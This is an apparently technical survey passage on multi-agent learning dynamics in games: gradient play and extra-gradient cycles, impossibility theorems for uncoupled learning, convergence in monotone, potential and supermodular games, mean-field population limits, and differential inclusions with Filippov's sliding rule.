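The circles around the origin do not attract nearby solutions, so one might dismiss them as a peculiarity of xy. But gradient play can also have attractors that are not Nash equilibria. In an earlier zero-sum example, such a point attracted the players only if the minimiser learned more than three times as fast as the maximiser. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show that this can happen at equal speeds too. One game in their family is

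f(x, y) = 3x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2,

where x minimises and y maximises. The mean ODE is dx/dt = −3x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x + y, and both its eigenvalues are −1, so every solution tends to the origin. Yet f(0, y) = y²/2, so the maximiser would gain by moving in either direction. If y rises, however, the minimiser lowers x until the maximiser's gradient turns negative and y falls again.

Players can also avoid a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players minimise the same cost x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can lower the cost by moving away from it while the other stays there. But if they move together to (s, −s), the cost falls by s². The origin is therefore a saddle of the mean ODE, and noise that acts in every direction drives the players away from it with probability one. This benefits both players because they share a cost. In games without a common cost, players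 may leave a Nash equilibrium and end up somewhere worse.

Mazumdar and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, gradient play converges to any equilibrium at which each player's cost curves strictly upwards in that player's own variable, once it is close enough. It can also converge to points that are not equilibria. In general games, it can do this and can also fail to converge to equilibria of this kind. They also sampled linear-quadratic games, in which two players steer a shared linear system and pay quadratic costs. Depending on the parameters, up to about a quarter of the games had a global Nash equilibrium that was a saddle, so policy-gradient learners would avoid it.

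Outside special classes of games, the ODE can do almost anything. Take any smooth ODE dx/dt = h(x), assign one player to each variable, and give player i a cost whose derivative with respect to x(i) is −h(i). Gradient play in this game then follows the chosen ODE exactly. Mazumdar and colleagues mention the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, as the gradient dynamics of a three-player game. With the usual parameters, the players can have the costs

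5x² − 10xy, y²/2 − xy(28 − z), 4z²/3 − xyz.

Each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own variable, so every player always has exactly one best response. The game has three Nash equilibria, all unstable. Typical solutions stay bounded but are chaotic and do not converge to any equilibrium.

### Cycles that survive a change of algorithm

Hsieh and colleagues prove that, if the steps shrink, the extra-gradient method does not avoid such cycles in general, even though it succeeds on xy. In one extra-gradient step, the trial point is a distance of order a from the current point, so its gradients differ from the current ones by order a. This bias vanishes as the steps shrink, so the method tracks the same mean ODE as gradient play. So do optimistic gradient methods, which reuse an earlier gradient for the trial step, and methods in which the players take turns.

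For an attractor of this ODE, Hsieh and colleagues prove that all these methods converge to it with probability as close to one as desired, if they start nearby with small enough steps. Their first example adds a small term to xy:

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The ODE is now dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), so the squared radius changes at rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). If ε is small, solutions are nearly circular, and averaging over a circle of radius r replaces y² with r²/2 and y⁴ with 3r⁴/8. The average rate is

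εr²(1 − 3r²/4),

which is positive for r² below 4/3 and negative above it. All solutions except the one at the origin approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15.

That game has no Nash equilibrium to miss, because its only equilibrium of the ODE is the origin, where the maximiser is at a local minimum. A different term gives a game in which the learners do miss one:

xy − εy²(1 − y²)².

At x = 0 the maximiser cannot get more than zero, which y = 0 achieves, and at y = 0 the minimiser is indifferent. The origin is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. The same averaging gives a rate of

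−2εr²(1 − 3r² + 15r⁴/8)

for the squared radius. Solutions that start within about 0.69 of the origin spiral into it, while those that start further out approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.06. With ε = 0.01 and no noise, the extra-gradient method with a fixed step of 0.1 still reaches the equilibrium, because its inward pull is stronger than the outward drift between the two radii. With a fixed step of 0.001 it can get stuck on the cycle, as it can with shrinking steps.

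Hsieh and colleagues give an example with a similar layout, where an unstable cycle surrounds a stable point near (0.08, 0.4) and an attracting cycle lies further out. They describe the stable point as a desirable solution, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the maximiser could gain by moving y from 0.4 to 1.2. They leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, for example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

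### What uncoupled rules can and cannot reach

The failures so far concern particular learning rules, but Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a large class can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if the equilibrium is unique. The class consists of smooth uncoupled rules in continuous time that have no memory beyond the current mixed strategies. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. This is a natural requirement, since learners rarely know what others want.

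The earlier game of three-player matching pennies shows the difficulty. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so in equilibrium player 1's probability of heads must make player 3 indifferent. That probability therefore changes if player 3's payoffs change slightly. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so for play to rest at equilibrium in both the original and the changed game, the rule must keep player 1's probability fixed at either value whenever player 1 is indifferent. Near the equilibrium, player 1 can therefore respond only to the current payoff advantage of heads over tails.

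The same holds for the other two players. Suppose that player i moves at speed s(i) times this advantage, and that success pays 1 and failure 0. The eigenvalues λ at the equilibrium then satisfy

λ³ = −8 × s(1) × s(2) × s(3).

If all the speeds are nonzero, at least one of the three eigenvalues has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable. When every speed is 1, the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.7i. Stochastic fictitious play can be stable here if its temperature is above 0.25, but its rest points are logit equilibria, which usually differ from the Nash equilibria.

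In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell studied whether random uncoupled rules for repeated games can guarantee that play converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. Rules that use only the last round cannot, but some rules that use the last two rounds can.

A theorem that Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove published in 2023 covers any rule in which the current mixed strategies determine the next ones, whether or not the rule is uncoupled and even if every player knows all the payoffs. For some games, no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. This is because an attractor that draws in the whole space of strategies cannot have a hole, but in some games the equilibria form a closed loop. These games are degenerate, so small changes in the payoffs break the loop. For approximate equilibria with a small enough error, however, the impossibility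 holds for a set of games with positive measure.

Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled rules with extra internal variables, which can store forecasts or past payoffs. In three-player matching pennies, suppose each player responds to a forecast of the advantage of heads half a unit of clock time ahead:

dp/dt = D + 0.5 × dD/dt,

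where p is the player's probability of heads and D is the current advantage. The eigenvalues become −1 and −1 ± 1.7i, so the equilibrium now attracts nearby solutions. The players still know nothing about one another's payoffs. Each can estimate dD/dt by comparing D with a running average of its own past values, and this average is the extra variable.

Toonsi and Shamma prove a general version of this result. If a finite game has a fully mixed equilibrium that is isolated and meets a regularity condition, there is a higher-order uncoupled rule under which nearby solutions converge to it exponentially fast. The same rule works in games with slightly different payoffs. They use the ODE method to extend the result to players who see only their own realised payoffs.

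The guarantee is local, so players who start far away may still cycle. The rule also depends on the game, and someone has to choose its coefficients. Toonsi and Shamma show that no single rule can give this guarantee for every game. They construct pairs of four-player games with the same payoff matrices. In one game the players influence one another in a ring, and in the other they interact in pairs. Linearising a given rule at the equilibrium produces two matrices that differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs. Exponential stability in both games would require all eigenvalues of both matrices to have negative real parts, which would give the determinants the same sign. A smooth rule that rests at the equilibrium in all nearby games can therefore make it exponentially stable in at most one of the two games.

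Some equilibria also require learning rules whose internal variables are unstable. Such a rule may fail to find the best action even when the payoffs never change, so a player trying to do well would have little reason to use it.

### Classes of games in which learning converges

For their whole family of learning rules, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the parts of the argument that do not depend on the details of the game. If a game meets a coercivity condition called subcoercivity, the limit sets of all these rules are internally chain transitive in the corresponding mean dynamics. Proving convergence to equilibrium still requires showing which internally chain transitive sets the game allows.

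In a potential game, the common potential rules out cycles, so under the conditions given earlier, learners who follow their payoff gradients approach rest points of the ODE. These points can still be saddles or minima of the potential. Mazumdar and colleagues show that noise in every direction prevents convergence to strict saddles, which include some Nash equilibria. The stable rest points are local Nash equilibria, and learners can reach them without knowing the potential.

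**Strictly monotone games.** With v(x) for the vector of all players' payoff gradients, a game is strictly monotone if

(v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) < 0 for all x′ ≠ x.

Such a game has at most one Nash equilibrium x*, and it has exactly one if the strategy sets are compact. At the equilibrium, v(x*) · (x − x*) is never positive, so strict monotonicity makes v(x) · (x − x*) negative everywhere else. Gradient play therefore always moves closer to x*, so {x*} is the only chain transitive set. If the players have different fixed learning rates, the same argument works after dividing each player's squared distance from equilibrium by that player's rate. For xy, v(x) · (x − x*) is always zero, so the solutions circle x*.

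Mertikopoulos and colleagues give competition between firms as an example. Firm i produces x(i) units at a cost of c(i) each, and the price is A − B times total output. If the firms change their outputs by d(1), d(2) and so on, the left-hand side of the condition is

−B × ( (sum of the d(i))² + sum of the d(i)² ),

which is negative unless nothing changes. Gradient learners in this market converge to the unique equilibrium, however many firms there are.

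Mixed strategies in finite games never satisfy the strict condition. If only one player's mixed strategy changes, that player's payoff gradient stays the same, so the left-hand side is zero. For finite games, Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a local version of the condition, in which v(x) · (x − x*) is negative for all other x near x*. This local condition holds exactly at strict Nash equilibria, where every player would lose by deviating. These equilibria are always pure, so the result does not establish convergence to mixed equilibria.

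Learning is especially fast near a strict equilibrium. Suppose two players each receive 1 if their actions match, and both choose the first action with probability 0.9. The first action's expected payoff is then 0.8 higher than the second's, and this advantage grows as the players choose the first action more often. Without noise, projected gradient play reaches the pure equilibrium in at most 0.125 units of clock time and stays there. Mertikopoulos and colleagues call sets with this kind of strict payoff advantage coherent. They prove that projection methods converge to such sets in a finite number of steps, under weaker step-size conditions than convergence usually requires.

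**Games with enough exploration.** Exploration can make a finite game strictly monotone. In the mean ODE of softmax Q-learning, a temperature T has the same effect as a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that this ODE converges to a unique logit equilibrium in any game with N players if every player's temperature satisfies

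T > δ(N − 1).

Here δ is the largest change in any player's payoff for a given action when one other player switches actions.

The required exploration can be so high that payoffs hardly affect behaviour. In three-player matching pennies, δ is 1, so T has to exceed 2. At T = 2, a player who could gain 1 for certain by choosing heads chooses it only 62% of the time. With ten players and the same δ, that falls to 53% at the threshold. The bound is sufficient but not necessary. In three-player matching pennies, the equilibrium attracts nearby solutions once T exceeds 0.25. Hussain and colleagues also give examples in which more exploration makes learning converge but lowers the players' payoffs.

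In a supermodular game, each player's actions are ordered, and a higher action becomes more attractive when others choose higher actions. For example, joining a messaging service becomes more useful as more people join. In strictly supermodular games, the mean ODE of stochastic fictitious play is cooperative in suitable coordinates, meaning that an increase in one variable never lowers the rate of change of another. Morris Hirsch proved that if every variable in a cooperative ODE also influences every other, at least indirectly, almost every bounded solution converges to an equilibrium.

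"Almost every" still allows unstable cycles and more complicated sets, which are also chain transitive, so the ODE alone does not guarantee that a noisy process converges. Benaïm and Faure (2012), in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, prove that noise in every direction keeps the process from converging to these sets when the step sizes are 1/n. Stochastic fictitious play always has this noise.

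Benaïm and Faure conclude that stochastic fictitious play converges in every strictly supermodular game, with any number of players and actions, if all players use the logit rule. The limit is a logit equilibrium that is not linearly unstable. For more general smooth choice rules, they show only that the process approaches a connected, ordered set of such equilibria, and it could keep drifting along that set.

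## Replacing a large population by its average

With many learners, a population limit that describes only the distribution of their parameters can replace the joint mean ODE. This works only if the learners are interchangeable, each influences any other only weakly, and their random errors do not stay correlated.

### From N learners to one distribution

Let x_i(t) be the parameters of learner i at time t. The empirical distribution μ_N(t) gives, for every set of parameter values, the fraction of the N learners whose parameters lie in that set. Suppose that every learner j influences learner i through the same function g, and that each pair's influence is divided by N:

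dx_i/dt = (1/N) × ( g(x_i, x_1) + … + g(x_i, x_N) ).

The right-hand side is the average of g(x_i, z) when z is drawn from μ_N(t), so the other learners matter only through their distribution. As N grows, μ_N(t) tends to a deterministic distribution μ(t), and each learner follows

dx/dt = average of g(x, z) over z drawn from μ(t).

Propagation of chaos is the result that, in this limit, learners who start out independent remain independent given the population's distribution. The mathematician Mark Kac used "chaos" to mean independence in the theory of gases, and the term is unrelated to chaotic dynamics.

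The standard proof pairs each real learner with an imaginary copy that has the same starting point and private noise but responds to the limit μ(t) instead of the actual population. The copies are therefore independent of one another. The average of g over N copies differs from its expected value by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of one term. This difference creates a gap between a real learner and its copy, and gaps that already exist widen it further. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the expected gap up to time T by C/√N, where C depends on T but not on N.

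The average over a population of N learners lies within about 1/√N of its limit. If 100 independent learners each choose an action with probability 1/2, the fraction who choose it has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which falls to 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 learners.

### How the error bound depends on N

Dividing each pair's influence by N also keeps the exponential factor in the tracking theorem's error bound from growing with N. The exponent is T times the Lipschitz constant of the joint update. Suppose g changes by at most LΔ when neither of its arguments moves by more than Δ. With the division by N, each learner's update also changes by at most LΔ, so the factor is exp(LT) for any number of learners. Without the division, N such changes add up, and the factor becomes exp(NLT).

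| Learners | Factor for LT = 1, influence divided by N | Factor for LT = 1, influence not divided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3 × 10^43 |

Errors can grow this fast. If g(x, z) = Lz, the division is omitted, and all learners are displaced by the same small amount, then the displacement grows exactly as e^(NLt).

If learners interact only with their neighbours on a network, the number of neighbours takes the place of N. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, study softmax Q-learners who play the same two-player game on every link and add up the payoffs. They prove that the joint ODE converges to a unique logit equilibrium if every learner's temperature exceeds δρ. Here δ measures how strongly the payoffs of two linked players rise and fall together (it is zero in a zero-sum game), and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency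 matrix, which equals d if everyone has d neighbours.

For a random network in which each pair is linked with probability p, their bound on ρ holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

ρ ≤ (N−1)p + √( 2(N−1)p(1−p) ln(2N/ε) ) + (2/3) ln(2N/ε).

The first term is the expected number of neighbours. If that number stays fixed as the network grows, the bound increases only like ln N. (The theorem for random networks, as printed, leaves out the factor δ, but the lemma behind it requires it.)

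In one of the games, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, δ is 0.2. With 150 learners, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the condition requires a temperature of about 4.9. In the simulations, temperatures below 2 were enough for all 50 runs to converge, even with more than 150 learners. With p = 0.75, runs could fail to converge with as few as 25 learners. These simulations used expected payoffs, so they test the joint dynamics without sampling noise.

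If the learners averaged their payoffs over d neighbours instead of adding them up, the condition would be that the temperature exceeds δ, whatever the value of d. But a bounded error constant does not justify a population limit. On a network where everyone has four neighbours, the constant stays bounded as N grows, yet each learner still responds to its four neighbours rather than to the population average.

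### Benaïm and Weibull's theorem

In a population game, each of N individuals uses one of d strategies, and payoffs depend on the share of the population using each strategy. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, compare such a population with an ODE for the d shares. At most one individual switches at a time, so an update changes each share by at most 1/N. Let D_N(T) be the largest distance between the actual shares and the ODE solution up to time T, where each update takes 1/N units of time. In the form given by Marmet (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size*, the theorem states that for every T there is a c > 0 such that, for every ε > 0 and all large enough N,

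P( D_N(T) > ε ) ≤ 2d exp(−ε²cN).

Marmet uses this bound to show that the expected error is at most of order 1/√N. Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, found the same rate in simulations of a related model.

The theorem is a version of the fixed-step tracking result, with step size 1/N. The constant c does not depend on N, because the ODE has d variables for every population size. But c does depend on T, shrinking roughly like e^(−2LT)/T, because the noise is multiplied by e^(LT). With L = 1, extending the horizon by one unit of time requires at least seven times as many individuals for the same guarantee.

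As an example, suppose that individuals meet at random and receive 1 if the other person uses the opposite strategy and 0 otherwise. If a share x uses strategy A, the expected payoffs are 1 − x for A and x for B. At each update, a random individual observes another one. If the two use different strategies, the first copies the second with probability 1 minus the first one's own expected payoff. The share of A then rises with probability x(1 − x)² and falls with probability x²(1 − x), so the mean ODE is

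dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

Solutions that start with both strategies in use converge to x = 1/2. The actual share fluctuates around that point with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N, or 5 percentage points for N = 100 individuals.

### A transport equation for Q-learners

Q-learners carry more information than a choice of strategy, so a population equation has to follow the distribution of their values. Consider again softmax learners in a game without states, with learning rate α. Let π_u(q) be the probability that a learner with values q chooses action u, X_u the average of this probability in the population, and r_u(X) the expected payoff of u against opponents who play these averages. As before, the value of u moves on average at speed

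v_u(q) = α π_u(q) × ( r_u(X) − q_u ).

Let p(q, t) be the density of learners with values q at time t. If there were a single value, the number of learners between two points a and b would change by the flow in at a, p(a)v(a), minus the flow out at b, p(b)v(b). Shrinking the interval, and adding up over all actions, gives the transport equation

∂p/∂t = − Σ_u ∂(p v_u)/∂q_u, where X_u = ∫ π_u(q) p(q, t) dq.

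The second formula closes the system, since the density determines the average behaviour, which in turn determines how the density changes. If all learners start with the same values, the density stays concentrated at a single point, and the equation reduces to an ODE for one learner playing against copies of itself.

Using r_u(X) assumes that opponents' actions are independent draws from the population average. Propagation of chaos justifies this assumption in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone else. Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogenous Interactions*, also distinguish complete networks, where the deterministic approximation works well when there are many agents, from incomplete ones, which need separate analysis.

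The equation also omits each learner's own sampling noise, which is justified only when the learning rate is small, even in a large population. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting pays 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, a defector's average payoff from four neighbours has a standard deviation of 1 if half the population cooperates. With a learning rate of α = 0.4, the stored value of defection fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many learners there are. The transport equation has no such spread because it moves every learner's values towards the same targets.

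These payoffs and this learning rate come from *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026). Its learners share a resource that recovers when enough of them cooperate, and the state of the resource changes the payoffs. The derivation makes a further approximation by replacing each learner's own probability π_u(q) in the speed with the population average X_u. The resulting error can be large, and adding learners does not remove it. In the paper's simulations, a learner who values cooperation 1 point more than defection cooperates 88% of the time. If the population average is 50%, the simplified equation updates both values at a rate of 50%, but the learner updates its value for cooperation at 88% and its value for defection at 12%.

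Wang and colleagues prove no error bound but test the equation in simulations on four kinds of network. The typical error in the cooperation rate and the resource level was on the order of 0.01, and it generally fell with more learners and more neighbours. The fit was visibly worse on networks that link points close together in space, where neighbours tend to share neighbours. So the equation can describe averages well even when it misses much of the variation among individuals. But these errors were measured in a case where a richer environment weakens the incentive to cooperate, which moves different starting points towards similar outcomes. When a richer environment instead rewards cooperation, the equation has two very different long-run outcomes, and small errors could matter far more.

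### Clusters, unequal learners and shared data

The condition that learners influence each other only weakly can fail in a population of any size. Suppose that a million learners form fixed pairs, and that both members of a pair receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Each learner is then affected only by its partner. At low temperatures, about half the pairs will settle on the first action and half on the second, so nearly every pair matches nearly every time. A population equation instead gives a 1/2 chance of a match, because it uses only the population average, which is 50% for each action.

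A pair approximation keeps this kind of correlation by tracking the joint distribution of linked learners. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, derive one for Q-learners on a network where each link has its own changing game state. To close the equations, they assume that the values of a neighbour's neighbour depend only on the neighbour in between. This assumption introduces no error for isolated pairs and is probably least accurate in dense clusters, where a learner's neighbours are often linked to each other.

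Geng and colleagues checked their equations against simulations of 100 learners with a learning rate of 0.001. In their main example, both game states are prisoner's dilemmas, but mutual cooperation usually leads to the state with higher payoffs. The equations correctly predicted that learners who care enough about future payoffs would come to cooperate almost all the time in both states. This is good evidence that the equations work on the networks they tried, lattices and random networks in which every learner has the same number of neighbours, but Geng and colleagues do not prove a bound on the error.

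How densely a group is linked also affects whether learning settles. Leonte and colleagues simulated 200 learners in a single network of five communities with different numbers of internal links. The sparser communities settled at lower temperatures than the dense ones. A single average over the population would hide this difference.

Learners who differ in their payoffs, learning rates or roles are not interchangeable, so each type needs its own distribution. If 10,000 learners divide equally into 100 types, each type has only 100 learners, and the fluctuations within it depend on that number. With only a few learners in total, averages are noisy, and each learner is a noticeable part of the average everyone responds to.

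**Shared training data.** Suppose that the random errors of N learners have standard deviation σ and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N ).

For ρ = 0.1, this variance never falls below 0.1σ², its value for ten independent learners. A thousand learners who share some of their training data can therefore have an average error about ten times as large as a thousand who do not. In the extreme case, identical learners who start from the same parameters and train on the same examples in the same order remain identical, so their average varies as much as a single learner does.

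Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, note that common randomness can keep learners correlated even in an infinite population. The limit is then a random path of distributions, and learners are independent only conditional on the common randomness. Smaller learning rates still help, because they average the shared noise over time, but adding more learners does not.

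### Population averages and single runs

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that population equations can misrepresent individual training runs. They compared one such equation, the replicator dynamics, with pairs of learners in four two-action games. In the replicator dynamics, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Table-based Q-learning and policy gradients followed these dynamics closely when learning rates were small. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, often deviated from them. In matching pennies they circled outwards, and in the game of chicken they drifted in a direction the equation did not predict.

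The table-based learners also came in pairs and followed the equation well, so the small number of learners cannot fully explain why the deep learners departed from it. For two learners, the replicator equation can be read as a mean ODE for their mixed strategies, which does not require a large population. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute the differences to features that the equation leaves out, such as function approximation, noisy gradients and target networks (delayed copies of the learner's network). Their results are therefore better evidence against using a simplified equation for deep learners than against population limits in general.

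The average over many runs can also differ from a typical run, even when the population is large and the equation is correct. In Wang and colleagues' model, where a resource rewards cooperation, a population ends up with either high cooperation and a rich environment or low cooperation and a depleted one, depending on where it starts. If a finite population starts close to the boundary between these outcomes, early fluctuations of order 1/√N can determine which one it reaches. The average over many runs is then an intermediate level of cooperation that almost no single run ends up with.

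### Long times in a finite population

Benaïm and Weibull's theorem holds over a fixed time while N grows. If N stays fixed and time grows, the outcome can be completely different. In the earlier example of imitation, the ODE solution tends to an equal split between the two strategies. But individuals copy only strategies that someone else is using, so a strategy that disappears by chance cannot come back. One strategy has a positive chance of disappearing from any mixture, so in every finite population everyone eventually uses the same strategy and receives nothing.

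Starting from an equal split, the average number of updates before this happens is close to 2^(N+1) for large N.

| Individuals | Average number of updates until one strategy disappears |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 2.4 million |
| 50 | 2 × 10^15 |

With 20 individuals, 2.4 million updates correspond to about 120,000 units of ODE time, so the ODE describes the population well for a long time before it fails. With 50 individuals, the failure is unlikely to matter in practice.

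Marmet proves a general result of this kind. Suppose the process has bounded noise and is eventually absorbed at the boundary, where some strategy is missing, and suppose the ODE has an attractor where all strategies are in use. If the process starts from its quasi-stationary distribution, the expected time to absorption is at least CNe^(γN) for some positive constants C and γ. This distribution is defined as it was earlier for surviving walkers, with populations not yet absorbed in their place. As N grows, it approaches an invariant measure of the flow, and under further conditions on rare events, that measure lies on attractors away from the boundary. For a large population, the quasi-stationary distribution therefore describes what one would observe better than the eventual absorbed state does.

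Softmax learners keep trying every action, so they have no absorbing state of this kind. They can still cross from one attractor to another, as the urn with a fixed number of balls did, and the waiting time is again typically exponential in N. In a working-paper version of their article, Benaim and Weibull (2000) show that if the ODE solution enters an attractor's basin, the population soon comes close to that attractor, with probability tending to one exponentially fast in N. It then stays there for a time that exceeds an exponential function of N.

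Learners can stop being independent much sooner. Dahiya and colleagues prove that in some networks with a fixed number of agents, whole groups converge to the same random limit. In a simple case of the earlier belief model, each of N agents endorses a claim with probability equal to the group's average belief, and each agent's belief is the average of their own past endorsements. Beliefs start at 1/2, which counts as one past round. The differences between agents shrink as they gain experience, because they all endorse with the same probability. But the early rounds permanently shift the group's average by a random amount, with a variance of about 0.16/N.

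For 1,000 agents, the correlation between two agents' beliefs across runs is about 6% after 100 rounds and 98% after 100,000. The correlation tends to zero as the population size N grows with the round held fixed, but it tends to one as the rounds continue with N held fixed. The rise toward one takes a number of rounds proportional to N, not exponential in N.

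## Update rules that jump and losses with kinks

The tracking theorem requires the averaged update to be continuous, and most of the results on speeds and populations require it to be Lipschitz. When players always choose the best action, the averaged update is usually discontinuous. A neural network's loss can also have no gradient at some points. The word "non-differentiable" covers both cases and a third, milder one.

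| Problem | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kink in the averaged update | The maximum in Q-learning | Tracking still holds, but eigenvalue tests can fail |
| Jump in the averaged update | Best responses and greedy choices | The ODE may have no solution, or several |
| Kink in the loss | Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) | The gradient is undefined at some points |

### Kinks in the averaged update

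A Q-learner's target for a state and action is r + γ max(Q₁, Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two actions in the next state. The target's slope with respect to Q₁ is γ when Q₁ is the larger value and 0 when it is the smaller. The slope changes abruptly at a tie, but the target doesn't jump. If the learner collects its data with a fixed policy, the averaged update is therefore Lipschitz, and the tracking and limit set theorems apply as before.

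Eigenvalue tests are less robust, because they need a matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium and a kink there leaves two. The two matrices may disagree, and averaging them can give the wrong answer. Take

h(x, y) = (−2x − y, 26x) for x ≥ 0, and (x − y, 1.25x) for x < 0.

The two formulas agree at x = 0. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 5i on the right and 0.5 ± i on the left. On each lap, a solution spends 0.63 units of time on the right, where its distance from the origin shrinks to 0.53 of its earlier value, and 3.14 units on the left, where the distance grows 4.8-fold. Each lap therefore multiplies the distance by about 2.6, so the origin is unstable, even though the eigenvalues of the average matrix have real part −0.25, which suggests stability. For a Q-table, the earlier contraction argument avoids this problem because it proves stability without using derivatives.

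### Jumps and differential inclusions

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows how a jump can leave an ODE without a solution. Let the velocity be −1 for x > 0 and +1 for x ≤ 0. A solution that starts at zero cannot stay there, because the velocity at zero is +1. It cannot leave either, because the velocity on each side points back toward zero. The corresponding recursion still behaves well, moving back and forth across zero by amounts that shrink with the step size.

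Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, deal with such rules by allowing a set of velocities F(x) at each point. The ODE becomes a differential inclusion,

dx/dt ∈ F(x),

and a solution is a path whose velocity lies in F(x(t)) at almost every time t. They assume that:

- F has a closed graph, so if points x(k) tend to x and velocities v(k) in F(x(k)) tend to v, then v is in F(x).
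- F(x) is non-empty, compact and convex for every x.
- No velocity in F(x) is larger than c(1 + |x|), for some constant c.

These conditions guarantee at least one solution from every starting point. To build F from a discontinuous h, one usually keeps the single velocity h(x) wherever h is continuous. At a jump, F contains the velocities that occur arbitrarily close to it and all their weighted averages. In the example, this gives F(0) = [−1, 1]. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026) uses this kind of construction for games with several types of player, and finds that the set at a jump consists of the weighted averages of finitely many vectors.

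The averages are needed because a process near a jump switches rapidly between the velocities on either side. Over a short stretch of clock time it may take thousands of steps, some at velocity −1 and some at +1, so its average velocity can be anything between the two.

With these changes, the limit set theorem also holds for the inclusion. Under the same conditions on boundedness, step sizes and noise as for an ODE, the limit set is internally chain transitive. Between jumps, a chain may now follow any solution that stays in the set. A set is invariant if at least one solution through each of its points stays in the set for all past and future time.

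The inclusion for −sign(x), with [−1, 1] at zero, shows why the definition of invariance requires only one solution through each point to stay in the set. A solution that starts at 3 reaches zero at time 3 and stays there. Solutions from different starting points merge, so a solution at zero now could have been anywhere in [−t, t] a time t earlier. If every past solution had to stay in the set, {0} would not be invariant. With only one required, {0} is invariant and is the only internally chain transitive set, so every bounded process that satisfies the other conditions converges to zero.

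Solutions can also split. In another example of Benaïm and colleagues,

F(x) = −x for x < 0, [0, 1] for x = 0, and 1 − x for x > 0.

A solution that starts at zero can stay there forever, or wait for any length of time and then move towards 1. The starting point therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even without noise. Every solution converges to 0 or 1, and these two points are the only internally chain transitive sets. In a learning process with persistent noise, 1 is the likely limit, because the velocity is close to 1 after any small push to the right of zero. This conclusion depends on the noise and doesn't follow from the inclusion alone.

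Differential inclusions can also replace ODEs in population limits. If people imitate whoever earns most, a tiny change in payoffs can change whom everybody copies. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) relates such populations to a differential inclusion. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) uses a theorem that links a population to its inclusion over a finite time as the population grows. Like Benaïm and Weibull's theorem, it does not determine what a population of fixed size does in the very long run.

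### Filippov's rule for sliding

When the velocities on both sides of a surface point towards it, a solution that reaches the surface has to slide along it. A rule of the mathematician Aleksei Filippov gives the sliding velocity. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the velocities on the two sides, and let n⁺ and n⁻ be the speeds at which they approach the surface. The sliding velocity is

α h⁺ + (1 − α) h⁻, with α = n⁻ / (n⁺ + n⁻).

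These weights make the movement towards the surface cancel. Suppose that h⁺ = (−3, 1) to the right of the line x = 0 and h⁻ = (1, 5) to its left. Then α = 1/4, and the sliding velocity is

¼ (−3, 1) + ¾ (1, 5) = (0, 4).

The process spends three quarters of its clock time on the left, because it returns from there at only a third of the speed.

If both velocities point across the surface in the same direction, the solution crosses it without sliding. If both point away from the surface, a solution can stay on it for any length of time and then leave on either side, so the prediction is no longer unique.

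Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent with discontinuity across a manifold*, applies the rule to training with a fixed step size. If the gradient jumps across a surface one dimension lower than the parameter space, and both sides push the parameters towards it, Filippov's weights determine a unique flow along the surface. A smaller set, such as a curve in three-dimensional space, is harder to handle because a process can approach it from infinitely many directions, and the requirement that movement towards it cancels no longer fixes all the weights. Borkar derives the remaining weights from the limit of small step sizes, under extra assumptions about the loss near the curve.

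### Classical fictitious play

Classical fictitious play uses exact best responses to the recorded frequencies, without the random shocks of the stochastic version. If x(i) is the record of player i's own actions, the inclusion is

dx(i)/dt ∈ (best responses to the other players' records) − x(i).

An indifferent player has several best responses, and the best-response set includes every mixture of them. A record stays constant under the inclusion exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

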